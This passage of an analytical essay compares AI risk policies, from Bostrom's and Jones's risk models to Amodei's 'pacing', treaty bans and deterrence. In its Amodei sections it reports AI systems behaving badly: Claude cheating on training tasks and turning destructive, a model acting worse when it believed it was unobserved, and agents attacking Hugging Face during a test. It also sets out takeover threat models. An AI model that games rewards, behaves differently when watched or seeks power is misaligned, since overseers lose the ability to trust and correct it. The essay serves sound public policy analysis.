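At the higher values of γ, longer lives justify far more risk than any amount of wealth does, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra money does.

Caring about the distant future, as Ines does, doesn't automatically make someone accept less risk. In Jones's model at γ = 2, if AI brings only wealth, giving future generations more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too.

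That result depends on the choice being between using AI now and never using it. A ten-year delay would only postpone the longer lives, and Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk has fallen may be best. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses in *'The AI Dilemma'*. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and reported that some pauses were worthwhile after all. Jones also treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would disagree and would accept less risk than his table allows.

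### Counting only people alive today

Philosophers call Omar's way of counting the person-affecting view. Bostrom (2026) works out what it implies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching one carries a risk x of killing everybody, people can expect to live another (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 unless the risk is above 97%. If the superintelligence improved medicine enough to add only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

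These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows the cases from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that start with a 50% risk. A fall of 10% a year means the risk drops each year by a tenth of its current level, from 50% to 45% and then to 40.5%.

| How he values years of life | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
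|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| As above, and life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| As above, but each extra year adds less than the last | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

How much a disagreement about values matters can depend on the facts, such as how quickly research reduces the risk. If research makes slow progress, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years across four ways of valuing the years. If research halves the risk every year, all four give a wait of between three and four years.

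Bostrom's model gives the same result for Omar's own choice. If he builds now at a 10% risk, people can expect 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years of life. If he waits ten years for a 5% risk, they can expect about 1,045, mainly because 22% of them die of other causes first.

But the model probably exaggerates the harm of a short wait. It assumes everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but Bostrom also reports that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. If about 8% of people died during the ten years, waiting would give roughly 1,230 years. Omar would still narrowly favor building, but he would wait if the delay cut the risk to 2%.

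Bostrom leaves future generations out of this paper, though he says they matter too. In 2003 he argued that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile, provided it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper defends the person-affecting view as one component of a more complicated ethics, and agrees that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children.

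Interests differ even among people now alive. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. People's opinions may not match these interests, since they also disagree about the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up and calls that position abhorrent. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65.

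### What a delay would change

Jones and Bostrom mostly calculate as if one decision-maker controlled AI for the whole world. The post *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". Bostrom makes the same point about his own models and says they don't by themselves support any particular policy.

He lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research even if the campaign for a pause failed.

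A small effect of this kind can outweigh the benefits of delay. Suppose Ruth thinks that if she stops and her rivals don't, the lead will pass to less careful developers and the risk will rise from 10% to 11%. Delay then gives her a 10% chance of gaining 50 units and a 90% chance of losing 10, which is an expected loss of 4 units. She would refuse to delay even if delay had no other drawback.

The benefit of a pause also depends on its timing. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system powerful enough to launch, because they can then study that system directly. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. A much earlier pause would achieve less and might leave people unwilling to pause again.

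This plan assumes that developers can safely study the finished system. The thesis matters here because a system that seeks power could do harm before anyone decides to launch it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking a test at the time. Someone who expects power-seeking to begin during testing has a reason to want the pause earlier.

### Whether to use the estimates at all

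Ines, Omar and Ruth all started from an agreed figure of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any such figure. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past is similar enough to a takeover by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

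That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

A forecaster's record doesn't help much in judging their estimates of very small risks, because someone can greatly overstate those risks and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. With one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

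Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They favor policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that everyone relies on estimates, whether or not they state them. If Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would increase the risk, she asks by how much. She argues that numbers make such beliefs clearer and show what would change them.

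In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The error rather supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have spotted it if the sceptic had only called the risk "very unlikely".

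Her evidence that forecasts can be accurate is weaker. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events, and they object to forecasts of events unlike any in the past.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. Someone else might place it on companies that expose the public to danger, and could then use the same uncertainty to argue for restrictions. These are competing rules for acting under uncertainty, and better forecasts would not settle which one to use.

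How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A researcher commenting on Gary Marcus's newsletter suggested first finding the estimate at which someone's decision would change. Suppose a delay halves the risk, whatever it is, and still loses 10 units. Ines should then delay if the risk is above 2%. The experts' median of 3% is above her threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it, so she needs to know whom to believe. Omar should delay only if the risk is above 20%. Even 12% is below that, so he can build without settling the argument.

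Another reader of the essay raised a problem that more accurate forecasts might not solve. To judge a policy, people need to know the risk with and without it. For an asteroid, they can estimate the danger if nobody acts and how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say what the risk would be without that effort. A single estimate of the chance of catastrophe also doesn't show how much any policy would reduce that chance.

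### When more research doesn't end the argument

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that research often fails to settle political disputes even when scientists do it well. One of his examples is the 2000 US presidential election, which turned on a seemingly simple fact, the number of votes in Florida. The certified margin was 537 votes, but officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted because the voter's choice seemed unclear. An unofficial recount of these ballots, sponsored by the Miami Herald, showed that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for a valid vote. Sarewitz doubts that a panel of experts could have found a number that both sides accepted, and the Supreme Court ended the dispute without one.

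In another case, oceanographers planned to measure global warming by sending sound through the sea. Biologists feared that the noise would harm whales. An official study could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. Each group took this as support for its own position, because the oceanographers wanted the measurements and the biologists wanted to protect the whales.

Sarewitz concludes that such controversies exist only because people's values and interests conflict, and that politics should deal with those conflicts openly. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that a scientific debate can stand in for a political one, and often does so badly because only people with credentials can take part. Arguments about why a model resisted shutdown could similarly stand in for a disagreement about whether a company may impose a small risk of extinction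 on everyone else.

Evidence is still useful. If a delay halves the risk, Ruth's threshold is 20%, the same as Omar's. Strong evidence that the risk was below 2% would then lead Ines, Omar and Ruth all to build, and strong evidence that it was above 20% would lead them all to delay. Between those figures, they could agree on the exact risk and still choose differently.

### When shared premises force a shared policy

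If two people agree on which policies are available, how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, how good the outcomes are and what rule to use for choosing, they will rank the policies the same way unless one of them makes a mistake. A disagreement about the rule alone can change the decision. Someone could accept all of Omar's figures and still refuse to build because they think it wrong to expose people to a risk of death without their consent.

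People can also reach the same policy without agreeing on all of this. If the delay meant losing 3 units instead of 10, Omar and Ruth would each gain 5 from it and Ines would gain 50, so all three would support it even though they would still disagree about whose lives count and what rivals would do.

People can accept even the strongest form of the thesis without agreeing on any of this. Someone who accepts Catastrophic Goal Pursuit might put the risk from building a superintelligence at 95%, with no prospect of reducing it. If she counts only the expected remaining years of life for people now alive, as in Bostrom's simplest model, she would expect 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years from launching at once and 40 from never launching, so she would launch. At a risk of 99%, she would expect only 14 years from launching, so she would never build it.

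## Stop, slow down or keep building

Among people who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, some want an international ban on superintelligence, some want a slowdown, and some run the companies trying to build superintelligence. Many of them agree that very capable systems might seek power, but their other beliefs lead them to different plans.

### A ban with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept the thesis in nearly its strongest form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies train AI systems but can't choose in any detail what the systems will want. They expect a superintelligence to have strange goals but no particular hatred of people. They think it would take the matter and energy that people need, and would have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off or build a rival.

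Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a treaty that stops everyone from building superintelligent AI. Countries would gather the most powerful chips in places that inspectors can monitor. They suggest banning anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods, and would have the treaty's members destroy a violator's data centre if nothing else worked.

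A rough calculation shows why they would restrict research as well as chips. Suppose developers use 4.5 times as much computing power each year, and better methods triple what each unit of it can do. Effective computing power then grows 13.5-fold a year. If a dangerous system is five years away at that rate, freezing the amount of computing power leaves only the threefold yearly gain from better methods, and the same progress takes about 12 years. The freeze would delay the system by about seven years but not prevent it.

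The thesis doesn't imply that alignment is impossible, but Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that nobody can align a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that there will be no second attempt. They argue that developers can study systems too weak to take over, but alignment has to hold once a system is strong enough to do so, and by then a mistake is final. In a reply to the physicist Max Tegmark's LessWrong post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), one reader calls this "deeply implausible", because researchers could learn a lot from systems that fall just short of superintelligence.

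The chess robot shows what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because it became dangerous as it became more capable, even though its values never changed. Engineers who had only watched the weaker robot would have thought it safe, but they could have predicted what the stronger one would do if they had known how it weighed an injury against a win. Whether developers get only one attempt therefore depends largely on whether they can find out what a system values, not just how it has behaved.

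The same reader also thinks the plan ignores politics. He complains that Yudkowsky wants a treaty far wider in scope than any existing one and leaves the details to others. He would have taken the plan more seriously if it had resembled New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, or the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that leaders have avoided nuclear war because they knew they would suffer from it too, and that they would have the same motive here if they understood the danger. This answers the worry that governments are too selfish to agree, but it requires governments to believe the forecast. The sceptics in the eight-week study hardly changed their forecasts after long discussions with people who were worried.

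### A prohibition until two conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a Statement on Superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports doing it.

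The Statement lists loss of control and extinction as concerns, along with lost freedoms and people becoming economically useless. It does not explain how an AI would come to seek power, so people can sign it without having a view on instrumental convergence.

The argument depends on the premise that the burden of proof lies with companies. On this view, they must show that superintelligence is safe before they build it, and the public must want it. Tegmark compares this with the rules for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them. He expects such standards would still allow powerful AI tools that cure diseases and raise productivity.

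A commenter who evidently works at OpenAI refused to sign because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, or on how to tell work on it from work on AI in general. He expected a prohibition to push development into secret projects, which he thought would be terrible for safety. Tegmark answered that legislators can settle the definitions once there is political will for a ban, as they have for other bans. Another commenter thought a ban might not need laws. In 1975, biologists observed a moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering through consensus and moral pressure alone.

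Those biologists were not competing for trillions of dollars, so their example is weak evidence of what AI companies would do. Tegmark's reply is better, though it doesn't answer the charge about secrecy. The first condition, broad agreement, may also be hard to meet. If AI experts keep disagreeing about the risk of extinction as widely as they did in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the prohibition could last for decades.

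### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was the most pessimistic forecaster in the table of Carlsmith's premises. He expected deployed systems to seek power in very harmful ways, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, but he favors a different policy.

In July 2026 he, Thomas Larsen and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, they think people can't prevent it forever but can choose how fast it arrives. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Several companies in several countries would then approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade, instead of the single year the group fears it might otherwise take. The companies would be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up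 a trained system, so that outsiders could check their work.

The plan also depends on extra years of research making superintelligence much safer, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt will happen as long as the methods stay the same, and on governments being able to detect cheating. Chips are the easiest thing to check, but on the invented figures above, a freeze on computing power in 2026 would delay the dangerous system only from 2031 to 2038. Delaying it until 2040 would also require some limit on research, which is much harder to inspect.

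The group also wants to spread power among more companies and countries, partly so that none can dominate. This would help less against loss of control if all the systems had the same faults. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, makes this point about any plan to have AI systems check one another. Companies train and align their systems in similar ways, so the methods may fail everywhere at once.

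Axios lists the political obstacles, which include a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Kokotajlo replied that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but anyone choosing where to put their effort also needs to know how likely the plan is to succeed and what happens if only half of it does.

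### Why Amodei opposed a slowdown in January

Amodei has warned about AI for years while running a company that builds it. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he presented the classic argument for power-seeking as a claim about training. In this argument, a model trained on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem and designing a drug, learns the general lesson that gaining power helps with all of them. It then applies that lesson to the real world, at people's expense.

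Amodei doesn't deny that power is useful, but he thinks pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks they assume that a model has one narrow goal and works out for itself how to achieve it. He says Anthropic's research has found a more complicated picture, in which models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they first learn from. Later training seems to select among these characters more than it gives the model a new goal, and it can also teach the model how to go about a task. In Thorstad's terms, Amodei accepts something like Goal Realization but doubts that Goal Pursuit follows from it.

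A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about the essay, objects that pessimists argue for this narrow focus at length rather than assuming it. He adds that a system could have complicated values and still behave as if it had a single goal. That is possible, but it is a claim about what training produces, and Amodei is right that it needs evidence from training.

Amodei finds it plausible, as a more moderate claim, that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these will be persistent and harmful, and that the harm could grow as models become more capable. He describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left cheating possible. In his account, Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person" and started behaving destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude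 that cheating was welcome. Amodei adds that a model might even seek power because it had picked up the personality of a power-hungry character, rather than as a means to another goal.

Amodei concluded that misalignment was a real risk, though not inevitable or even probable from first principles. In January he supported research on training and on looking inside models, along with laws that make large AI companies disclose how they test for danger. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could enforce an agreement. He would instead deny those countries advanced chips. This might give democracies a lead of a few years, and they could use some of that time to build more carefully.

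The main premise he adds is therefore about rival governments, and he was surprisingly confident of it. He distrusts predictions about AI based on incentives, but he used the incentives of authoritarian governments to predict that they would never agree to stop. An agreement on AI would be unprecedented, which makes that prediction uncertain too. His point about enforcement is stronger, although a large violation would be hard to hide because training the most capable systems takes so many chips.

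### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signers, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

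The signers ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explain that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague.

Asking for the option to slow down is different from asking for a slowdown. The request doesn't specify what danger would justify using the tools, who would decide, how long the delay could last or whether China would have to take part. "Pace" might mean a slightly slower schedule or a complete stop. "Automated AI development" might mean only AI systems that carry out AI research, or nearly everything the leading companies do.

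This vagueness probably helped the letter attract signers. Someone who wants a ban could sign because inspectors would need the same tools to enforce one, and so could someone who hopes the tools are never used. Amodei could sign even though he had called a substantial slowdown untenable only six months earlier. One of his reasons had been that nobody could enforce an agreement, and the letter calls for work on enforcement.

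State lawmakers made a more urgent request in September. The employees had asked a government to act, but the sponsors of three state AI safety laws told the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

Each company has a reason to wait for the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement among company leaders that a slowdown may be necessary, but that none of them can afford to slow down alone. To illustrate, suppose two companies each value the possible outcomes like this:

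| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 8 | 1 |
| This company races | 10 | 4 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 4, although they would get 8 if both slowed down.

Now suppose both companies decide that a race is likely to end in disaster, so that racing alone is worth only 6 and racing together only 2. Each then does better by slowing down if the other slows down (8 against 6) and by racing if the other races (2 against 1). They no longer need to punish cheating, but each needs good evidence that the other has slowed down. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast would see no value in winning the race, and so no reason to run it. People who fear the same outcome have less reason to break an agreement, so views about danger can affect how feasible one is.

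### Why Amodei called for a slowdown in September

Anthropic's position had already shifted somewhat by June, when it warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. It also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

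In September, Amodei (2026) stated explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly a large group of them could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

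Neither reason is the classic argument he had criticised in January. His view of the thesis doesn't seem to have changed. But he had also written in January that stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger might justify much stronger action, and he evidently thought such evidence had emerged over the summer.

His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to how fast they advance. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

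Checking how models are trained matters because tests of finished models can be misleading. Amodei reported in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests. A model behaved worse when researchers altered it internally so that it believed nobody was testing it.

Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared working on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom reasoned similarly when he recommended pausing late rather than early.

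How much a year or two would help depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. Research that halves the risk every year would bring a 10% risk down to 2.5% in two years, while research that cuts it by only 1% a year would leave it at 9.8%. Amodei's plan needs a rate closer to the first, and his evidence for that rate is mainly that current models are useful to study.

The plan also depends on China remaining behind. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, explains that Amodei wants tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy, so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. This makes his last step harder, since he is asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.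 The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concluded from these reactions that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

### What a pause that included everyone would test

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, allow independent testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and govern the pace of progress at the frontier.

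He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it.

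Only the first reason is about rivals. In December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered, and presumed that he wouldn't. If Amodei would want one, his disagreement with people who want a ban is mostly about feasibility; otherwise, they would disagree even if China signed a perfect treaty.

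That seems the more natural reading, because the other two reasons would still apply under such a treaty. One depends on values, since people who want a ban also expect benefits from AI but don't think these justify the risk. The other is a factual claim about alignment, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it or how he would find out if it were false. The embedded evaluators are a partial answer, since they might notice a danger the company had missed. But Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

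### Deterrence between rival states

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their strategy starts from what a government would do if it saw a rival getting close to superintelligence, and relies on neither a ban nor a voluntary slowdown. The rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of its AI. Either outcome could threaten the government's survival, so it has a reason to sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and later perhaps by bombing data centres.

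They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect it to deter any state from making a sudden bid for superintelligence. Meanwhile, states would continue to develop AI and keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. They would also compete in ordinary ways, such as by making more of their own chips.

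Hendrycks and his co-authors take loss of control seriously, but deterrence would work in much the same way even if the instrumental convergence thesis were false. Suppose a government puts the harm from a rival's superintelligence at 100 units, whether the machine obeys the rival or escapes and seeks power for itself, and the harm from sabotage at 20, including the risk of war. The government should sabotage the project once it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of success.

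It would matter more if the project belonged to an ally. Suppose the ally is certain to succeed, and an obedient superintelligence under its control would do the government only 10 units of harm. If the machine has a 10% chance of escaping, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, and the government should leave the project alone. If the chance is 30%, the expected harm is 37, and the government should consider sabotaging the ally's project.

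The extra premise is that governments can tell how close a rival is and can stop it without starting a major war. This is the plan's weakest point. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves in many small steps, and nobody has agreed which of them should provoke an attack. A government might therefore strike too early out of fear or too late out of hope. Defenders can reply that nuclear deterrence also survived much uncertainty, and that the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. That reply works best while progress depends on enormous data centres. If AI systems rapidly improve their own methods, as Amodei fears, other governments would get much less warning.

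Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a government might have to attack a data centre. In their proposal, the attack would enforce a treaty that binds everyone, including the attacker, whereas under deterrence each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

### Facts, values or feasibility

When Tegmark promoted the 2025 Statement, he divided the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely, usually arguing that someone will build it anyway and that it had better be a responsible company or country. Camp B doesn't want to race. He noted that people from both camps, including Amodei and Altman, had signed a short statement about extinction risk in 2023. He offered the 2025 Statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, but none signed.

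Several replies suggest that the split is mostly about feasibility. One commenter said that the first camp works on making superintelligence safe because it thinks stopping the race is nearly impossible, while the second works on stopping the race because it thinks making superintelligence safe during a race is nearly impossible.

But two people can agree about how hard the race is to stop and still join different camps. Suppose each can either campaign to stop it or work on safety. Both think campaigning has a 20% chance of success, and that success guarantees survival. One thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the race, which safety work would raise to 65%. Campaigning gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, so she works on safety. The other thinks the chance is only 10%, or 20% with safety work. Campaigning gives him 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%, so he campaigns. They disagree about how hard alignment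 is, which is a question of fact. One commenter said he had wanted to build superintelligence before someone evil did, but changed sides when he realised how hard it was to align.

People also disagree because their values differ. A commenter who had signed the 2023 statement said he would happily accept the new statement's first condition, about safety, but not its second, about public support, because the public had once opposed things he considered clearly good, such as the smallpox vaccine and seat belts. Another thought it grossly immoral to expose people to extreme risks without their consent just because a calculation favoured it. A third considered the race unacceptable even if the winner kept control of its AI, because either the winner or the AI would have total power over humanity.

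Hardly any of these replies dispute that power is useful to an AI. The reader who criticised Yudkowsky's politics also doubted the orthogonality thesis and the claim that a system will pursue unintended goals in unfamiliar situations. Both doubts concern whether a superintelligence would have bad goals rather than what it would do if it had them.

Tegmark's camps are also too broad to predict policy well. He associates Camp A with voluntary commitments by companies, but Amodei wrote in January that legislation was the only solution to the risks of uncontrolled AI. He has since proposed speed limits. Camp B includes people who never want superintelligence and people who want it once it is safe, though several commenters thought both groups should do the same things for now. Kokotajlo belongs in Camp B if the question is whether to race, but he plans for superintelligence to arrive by 2040.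 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fit neither camp well, because they accept competition between states but want to deter anyone from winning it outright.

### The five programmes compared

| Position | View of the thesis | Added premise | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Accept it in nearly its strongest form | Nobody can align a superintelligence with present methods, and the first failure is final | A treaty that bans superintelligence, monitors chips and restricts research |
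| Statement on Superintelligence | Signers need not have one | Builders must prove that it is safe, and the public must want it | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues | Kokotajlo expects very harmful power-seeking | Extra years make AI safer, and governments can verify a slowdown | An agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence to 2040, with open companies |
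| Amodei | Doubts that power-seeking follows from first principles, but considers it one of several real dangers | Careful companies can build AI safely, and authoritarian states must not lead | Continued building at a slower pace, with embedded evaluators, new laws and chip controls |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Take loss of control seriously, but deterrence doesn't depend on the thesis | States can detect and sabotage a rival's project without a major war | Deterrence, limits on the spread of chips and dangerous models, and competition |

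## Changing the systems or bargaining with them

All these programmes concern how fast people build very capable AI and who builds it. Other researchers take the thesis as a reason to build different systems, or to treat AI systems differently, whatever the pace. An AI with no goals has nothing that survival could help it achieve. An AI whose goal is to give people what they want, but which isn't sure what that is, has a reason to let them switch it off. And an AI that gains more from trading with people than from fighting them may leave them alone even if its goals differ from theirs.

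### An AI that explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, wants developers to focus on systems that are not agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, called Scientist AI. One part proposes theories that might explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions.

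The answers are probabilities that take account of every plausible theory. Suppose someone asks how likely a new drug is to damage a patient's liver. In this invented example, the system assigns a 70% probability to a theory that implies a 1% risk, and 30% to a rival theory that implies a 20% risk. The answer is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 6.7%. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 1% and be dangerously overconfident.

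Today's leading systems learn by imitating people and by collecting rewards, and Bengio and his co-authors think either method could produce an agent that protects itself. Their proposed Scientist AI would learn to explain human behaviour without imitating it. For example, given a story about a robot that pleads for its life, it would try to explain why somebody wrote the story.

The argument for danger applies to agents with goals, and Scientist AI is supposed to have none. But a system that only makes predictions could acquire something like a goal. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may help her win, so influence would be useful to a system that learned to make its own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the system's training separate from its effects on the world. They would also ask it what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist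 or had no effect on anything else.

They expect this kind of system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power brings it closer to that solution. However, this is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite computing power. With finite computing power, a real system will still make errors, and only experiments with real systems can show how much those errors matter.

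### Whether anyone would choose it over an agent

The main objection is that agents are more useful, so companies will build them anyway. A customer who wants to book a holiday would rather have an AI that books it than one that estimates the chance of rain. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and they argue that commercial and military competition favours more autonomous systems.

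They reply that many of the benefits don't require an agent. For example, a system that predicts the results of possible experiments can help scientists choose the most informative one. They also reply that Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent did anything important, the guardrail would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was above some limit.

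This is a good reply to the objection that the proposal is useless in a world full of agents. But a guardrail works only if it can predict the results of an agent's plan, which may be hard when the agent is highly capable and is trying to hide something. Someone also has to choose the limit, and Ines, who counts everyone who might live in the centuries ahead, would presumably set it lower than Omar, who counts only people alive now.

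Competition is a problem for guardrails too, since a company that left them out could sell a faster agent. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can solve this. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on restrictions if they can get most of the benefits of AI without dangerous agents. Meanwhile, they want people to apply the precautionary principle by not building superintelligent agents until someone can make them safe by design.

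Most of the proposal's authors work at universities or at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Most money for AI research comes from private investors, who are likely to prefer agents they can sell.

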